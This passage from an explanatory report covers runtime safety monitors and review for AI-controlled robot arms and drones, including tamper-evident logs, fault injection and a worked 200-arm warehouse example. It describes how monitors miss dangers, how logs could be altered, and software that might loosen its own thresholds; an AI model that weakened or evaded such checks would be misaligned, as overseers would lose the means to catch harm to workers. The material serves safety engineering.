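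The Omnibus also redefined "safety component", which affects how manufacturers might design an enforcement layer. AI now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI camera that stops the arm when it detects a worker meets the first condition. A camera that only lets the arm run faster when an aisle looks empty meets the second if a missed worker could be injured, even if the manufacturer calls it an efficiency tool.

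A manufacturer could use the same definition to argue that its AI planner isn't a safety component. If an ordinary, verified scanner always stops the arm in time, a mistake by the planner might not endanger anyone. Accepting this argument would give manufacturers a reason to use a simple enforcement layer. But the argument works only for dangers that the layer covers, and the scanner wouldn't help if, for example, the planner stacked leaking batteries beside a heater.

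Similarly, when the Commission writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account. A delivery drone in Europe may therefore meet those requirements through aviation law.

### What would the US drone rule require?

In the United States, companies that want to fly drones beyond the operator's sight have mostly needed individual exemptions. Part 108, which the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed in August 2025, would replace these with general rules. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. The review was still under way in early December, shortly before the legal deadline of 7 December for publication, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

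The final text may therefore differ from the proposal, though probably not by much. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a senior transport official saying that what is already public is "very much what's coming".

The FAA's proposed rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight would require operators to get approval for the area where they plan to fly and to complete certain checks before each flight. Drones would normally stay below 400 feet (about 122 metres) above the ground, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) adds that operators would have to train staff, keep detailed records and have cybersecurity procedures, all of which a reviewer can inspect.

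The main duty to act during a flight is to detect and avoid other aircraft. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) describes a proposed right-of-way rule that would be difficult to turn into a check. Crewed aircraft would have to give way to the drone unless one of these exceptions applied:

- The aircraft is broadcasting its position through an approved system.
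- It is in the controlled airspace around a busy airport (Class B or C).
- It is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is over an area in the highest category of population density.

A drone can check its airspace and the population density against a map, but it may be unable to determine whether a low helicopter is about to land. The broadcast exception is more dangerous because a missing signal could mean that the aircraft isn't broadcasting, which may give the drone priority, or that the drone's receiver has failed. If a monitor lets the drone continue whenever it receives no signal, the drone could fly into an aircraft that has the right of way.

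Even when the receiver works, a pilot may have little time to give way to a drone. If a light aircraft at 50 metres per second and a drone at 15 are flying towards each other, and the pilot first notices the drone 500 metres away, they would meet in less than eight seconds. The drone should therefore avoid any aircraft it detects, even if the law requires the pilot to give way.

Many commenters on the proposal objected that the changing priorities would cause confusion. The FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026 to ask about this and about detecting other aircraft. AVweb reports that a later study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

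### Can Remote ID replace a flight barrier?

The proposal also requires remote identification. Under the existing US system, Remote ID, a drone broadcasts its identity and position while it flies, along with the position of its control station or take-off point. Police could use this to find a person flying a drone near an airport, whereas a software barrier would stop the drone from entering the area.

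| Situation | Barrier in the drone | Remote ID |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot doesn't know about the restriction | The drone stops at the boundary | The drone enters, and authorities may find the pilot |
| The pilot wants to break the rule | Works unless the pilot disables it or uses a drone without one | Works unless the pilot disables the broadcast |
| The drone's map is out of date | It may block a legal flight or allow an illegal one | Authorities can compare its position with the current map |
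| A rescue crew has permission to enter | The crew may have to unlock the drone first | The crew can fly and explain afterwards |
| Nobody nearby is receiving the broadcast | Still works | Provides no evidence |

DJI relied partly on Remote ID to justify replacing its US no-fly zones with warnings in January 2025. The change removed a source of mistaken blocks, but penalties deter only people who know they are breaking a rule and expect to be caught, and a pilot who dismisses a warning without reading it may do neither.

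Testing whether the change made flying less safe would require comparing violations per flight near the same sites before and after January 2025. The total number of violations could rise because more people were flying, or because Remote ID made violations easier to detect. The comparison would also need to separate accidental violations from deliberate ones, since the old barrier was probably best at preventing accidental ones.

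## How can an operator combine the two?

Current laws let the operator decide most of how to combine enforcement with review. Runtime enforcement suits violations that happen fast and can be measured, such as a robot arm moving while a worker is too close. Reviewers can then check whether the rule, the monitor and the fallback action are still right.

Aviation already divides the work this way for TCAS, an airliner system that issues instructions to pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Only a machine on board can produce that instruction in time. But MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports that monitoring by the FAA and its European counterpart, Eurocontrol, led to two proposals to change the system's logic. One concerned reversals, in which TCAS issues an instruction to climb and then one to descend. The designers had based the reversal logic partly on engineering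 judgement, and experience in service forced a re-evaluation.

### What should the intervention log hold?

For the warehouse arm, a useful log would contain the following.

| Item | Example | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:07.25 | Which outside video to compare |
| State | Arm moving at 1.0 m/s, worker 1.19 m away | Whether there was a danger |
| Command | "Move to shelf 4" | What the primary controller was trying to do |
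| Rule version | Stopping rule 7, software 3.2 | Whether the arm had the current rule |
| Action | Full braking | Which fallback action the arm used |
| Outcome | Stopped 0.34 m from the worker, restarted after 2 minutes | Whether the action worked and what it cost |
| Enforcement off | 22:10 to 22:25, to clear a jam | When nobody had protection |

The log also needs the arm's operating hours and a regular "heartbeat" message from the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking for missing heartbeats while the machine runs. Logging the heartbeats also lets a reviewer tell a quiet week from one when the monitor had crashed.

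*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for a robot's version of an aircraft flight recorder. The recorder logs the time on both the robot's clock and its own, because the two may differ. It also has separate fields for the position a motor was told to reach and the position it reached. But the draft makes nearly all the operating data optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, and has no specific field for the rule version. An operator could follow the draft and still be unable to work out which rule the robot was applying.

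### How can the operator protect the log?

Recorders often overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives typical capacities of 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft and as little as 30 seconds for a car. A robot arm that works 16 hours a day and stores 25 hours of data will overwrite its record of a Monday morning near miss by Tuesday afternoon. The arm should therefore copy its record of every intervention, including the data from just before and after, to a second location.

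A crash or power cut can also destroy records. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a recorder with its own power supply that monitors the robot's data without interfering with its operation.

Records need a different protection against deliberate changes. The draft by Winfield and colleagues gives each record a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents. This can catch accidental damage, but the checksum is non-cryptographic, so somebody who alters a record could calculate a new one. A stronger method is for each entry to include a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain of hashes from that point on.

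Someone who controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain or delete its latest entries. The operator can make this detectable by regularly sending the newest hash to an outside organisation. *Accountability of Things* (2023) proposes a similar scheme, which uses a trusted third party to make tampering evident across large numbers of devices. Manufacturers may soon have more guidance from a draft European standard, listed in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), that covers logging and evidence collection for industrial machines.

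### What evidence can fill the gaps in the log?

Even a perfectly protected log will have no record of a worker the scanner never detected. The operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as video from ceiling cameras, complaints and accident reports. In the Waymo case, this evidence came from cameras on school buses.

The FAA does something similar for TCAS. Its programme records the TCAS instructions that aircraft transmit to the ground and compares them with separate surveillance data (Olson and Olszta, 2010, *TCAS Operational Performance Assessment in the U.S. National Airspace*).

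For the arm, a reviewer can look in the log for each accident, complaint or near miss. If one isn't there, the monitor has a blind spot. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, recommend the same check for automated vehicles, looking for losses that occurred without early warning from the operator's safety measures.

Complaints and accident reports are incomplete because people may not notice a near miss or may be afraid to report it. They also arrive after someone has been in danger. Engineers can get evidence sooner through fault injection, which means introducing faults and checking whether the monitor detects them.

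### How does fault injection test a monitor?

To inject a fault, an engineer chooses where in the software it occurs, what triggers it and which value it changes, as *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes for a surgical robot. On the warehouse arm, an engineer could freeze the scanner's distance reading when a dummy on a trolley comes within two metres. The monitor should detect that the reading has stopped changing and brake the arm.

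The test needs its own evidence of what happened. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) replayed a surgical robot's movements and altered only certain parts, which isolated the effect of each fault. It used camera images to determine independently whether the robot had failed.

The engineer also has to confirm that the fault took effect. If the arm was already still, a frozen reading wouldn't have tested anything. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system for simulated robots that includes this check. They tried eight types of fault on two learned controllers and six tasks, and obtained valid results for 63 of the 74 combinations that made sense.

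Some faults swapped the objects in an instruction or made the robot release an object before the receiver was ready. In 82 valid runs, the robot violated a safety requirement but still completed its task. An operator who measured only task completion would have counted all 82 as successes.

Timing matters too, so Tsai and Hariri placed faults near decision points, such as the approach to a restricted area, to test whether the monitor would act while the car could still recover.

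Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, tested real robot software by replaying recorded messages with altered values. Of the 27 bugs they found in one unmanned ground vehicle, they caught 22 only because they checked safety limits as well as looking for software crashes. In the drone software ArduPilot, this was true of only 2 of 16 bugs.

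ArduPilot also broke its speed limit without any injected fault. Its total speed exceeded the limit even though its speed in each direction did not. With a limit of 5 metres per second, for example, a drone flying north at 4 and east at 4 is travelling at about 5.7.

A simulation includes brake wear only if someone programs it in, so operators need some tests on real machines. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of small drones with a safety system that runs independently of the autopilot and can start a contingency action automatically or through the pilot.

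### Which five measures should a reviewer track?

| Measure | Formula | Meaning of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per operating hour | I / H | I interventions in H hours |
| Nuisance share | N / R | N nuisance activations among R interventions reviewed |
| Smallest remaining margin | min(g₁, g₂, …) | g is the distance left to the limit at the closest point of each encounter |
| Share of time with enforcement disabled | H_off / H | H_off is operating hours without enforcement |
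| Detection rate under injected faults | D / F | D faults detected in time, out of F that took effect |

Researchers already use similar measures. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) compares enforcement designs by how far they stay from danger, how many times they switch controllers, what share of the time each controller is in charge and how much computing time they use.

A measure is more useful if the operator decides in advance which value should cause concern. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, which link a measure and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. For the arm, the claim might be that it always stops before reaching a worker. In the earlier calculation, the arm starts to stop when it is 1.19 metres from the worker and should still be 0.3 metres away once it has stopped, which allows for a reaching hand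 and measurement errors. A stop that leaves less than 0.3 metres would breach the threshold, even if nobody was hurt.

That makes the margin a leading indicator, because it can warn of an accident before one happens. The number of injuries is a lagging indicator, and Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. They also note that a claim can be false even when every indicator looks fine.

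Deciding what counts as a nuisance can take careful work. Olszta and Olson analysed 36,689 TCAS instructions from five busy areas to find out whether some were unnecessary. One suspected cause of unnecessary instructions was a mismatch between the system's alert criteria and the vertical gaps that air traffic controllers normally and safely leave between aircraft. So a monitor can work as designed and still cause nuisance activations if its rule doesn't suit normal operations.

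### Is a falling number of interventions good news?

The number of interventions depends on both the controller and the monitor:

interventions = (dangerous situations × share detected) + false alarms

The following invented figures are per 1,000 operating hours.

| | Dangerous situations | Share detected | False alarms | Interventions | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 95% | 2.5 | 12 | 0.5 |
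| The controller improves | 5 | 95% | 2.5 | 7.25 | 0.25 |
| The scanner gets dirty | 10 | 47.5% | 2.5 | 7.25 | 5.25 |

The fall in the log and the nuisance share would be the same in both cases, but the arm with the dirty scanner misses 21 times as many dangers as the arm with the better controller. Injected faults can expose the difference if they test the scanner itself, for example with a dummy. A fault added to the software behind the scanner wouldn't reveal a dirty lens. Ceiling video would also help.

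### How might this work for 200 warehouse robots?

Suppose an operator has 200 of the warehouse arms, divided equally among five warehouses. Each arm works 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 800,000 hours. All the figures in this example are invented.

The operator uses this sampling plan:

- Each month, reviewers watch video of 50 interventions, with ten chosen at random from each warehouse.
- They also examine every stop that left less than 0.3 metres.
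- They watch two hours of ceiling video a month from each warehouse, taken from busy periods with no logged interventions.
- Each quarter, engineers inject 105 faults.

Over the year, 20 of the 420 injected faults had no effect, so the engineers leave them out of the detection rate.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | 8,800 / 800,000 | 0.011 | A monthly change of more than 25%, up or down |
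| Nuisance share | 168 / 600 | 28% | More than 40% |
| Smallest margin | Lowest of all encounters | 0.08 m | Less than 0.3 m |
| Time disabled | 1,600 / 800,000 | 0.2% | More than 1% for any arm |
| Detection rate | 388 / 400 | 97% | Less than 95% |

The fleet average for disabled time could be misleading. If all 1,600 hours came from one arm, that arm would have worked without protection for 40% of the year, so the operator sets that threshold for each arm.

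Some events also trigger an immediate review. In February, after staff at one warehouse moved the shelves, a reviewer walked around the robot arms with a test object and found that a shelf now blocked part of two scanners' view. Staff moved that shelf the same day.

The next review followed a cluster of interventions in May, when three arms beside a loading dock each stopped at least seven times in one week. One of those stops left only 0.08 metres of clearance. An arm averages about 0.85 interventions a week. If interventions were independent, an arm would have six or more in a week by chance only two or three times a year across the whole fleet, so the operator investigates every such case.

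The ceiling video showed electric carts passing at 3 metres per second. The warehouse had leased them in April without telling the safety team. The arms started to stop when a cart was 1.19 metres away, but a cart at that speed requires 1.75 metres. A collision was possible unless the driver braked or turned away, as the driver in the video did.

The operator changed the rule to limit arms beside a cart route to 0.5 metres per second. It could instead have increased the trigger distance to 1.75 metres, but then the arms would also have stopped for more people walking safely past. With the speed limit, the required distance is about 1.14 metres, so the existing trigger is early enough. Engineers confirmed this with a dummy on a moving cart. The number of interventions hardly changed, because the trigger distance stayed the same, but the smallest margin at those arms rose above 0.3 metres.

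In September, the operator received a software update that was meant to reduce false alarms. The operator first tried it in shadow mode, which an opinion piece in VentureBeat recommends for business software. For two weeks, the new version received live data from 20 arms while the old version stayed in control. The old version stopped the arms 34 times, while the new one would have stopped them only 18. Of the 16 stops it would have left out, nine were false alarms, but seven involved a worker in danger.

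Engineers then injected 100 faults into the new version on a test arm, and it detected only 71. It was discarding brief scanner readings as noise, including readings of people who crossed the edge of the monitored area quickly. The operator rejected the update.

### What does the combination cost?

Suppose a video review takes five minutes, a fault test takes ten minutes and each immediate review takes 40 hours. With the ceiling video, the programme needs about 360 hours of work a year, or less than two hours per arm. Watching all 8,800 interventions would take more than 730 hours and still wouldn't reveal the workers the monitor missed.

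This leaves out the cameras, data storage and lost production during tests. Writing down the safety limits can also take work, as most of the systems Zizyte and colleagues tested had no testable safety specification. They argue that once the limits exist, monitoring them during fault injection adds little cost.

### How can the operator protect workers' privacy?

Ceiling video and robot logs also record how people work. The draft by Winfield and colleagues allows camera images and sound recordings. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left it to future research to work out how to keep such records private.

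The arm's log usually has to include a worker's distance and speed, but not their name. The operator could keep video only from sampled periods and the time around interventions, blur faces, and delete the video after 90 days unless investigators need it. If the operator stores the video separately and puts only its hash in the log, staff can delete the video without breaking the chain that protects the log. The operator should also promise not to use the recordings to measure productivity or punish minor mistakes, because workers who fear this may cover the cameras or stop reporting near misses.

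### Who may change a rule?

The governance layer that Qin and colleagues propose also defines when a person may approve, interrupt or take over an action. Someone who is allowed to stop a robot arm shouldn't automatically be allowed to change its rules.

A shift manager should be able to slow or stop a robot arm immediately. Loosening a rule should require approval from a safety engineer who isn't responsible for production targets, followed by new fault tests. The log should record who approved the change, why, and when it took effect.

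Qin and colleagues suggest that software could also use log data to adjust thresholds automatically. That could be dangerous if the software loosens a limit when alarms decrease, because a monitor that is getting worse at detecting problems also raises fewer alarms, so its limit would gradually loosen. Software could propose such a change, but a person should approve it.

Someone must also be responsible for acting on what a review finds. Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from reducing speed to grounding the whole fleet. Zizyte and colleagues reported to the developers of one assistance robot that its arm could hit its own body. The developers didn't fix the fault, and the arm later hit the robot's body, damaging the gripping tool beyond repair.
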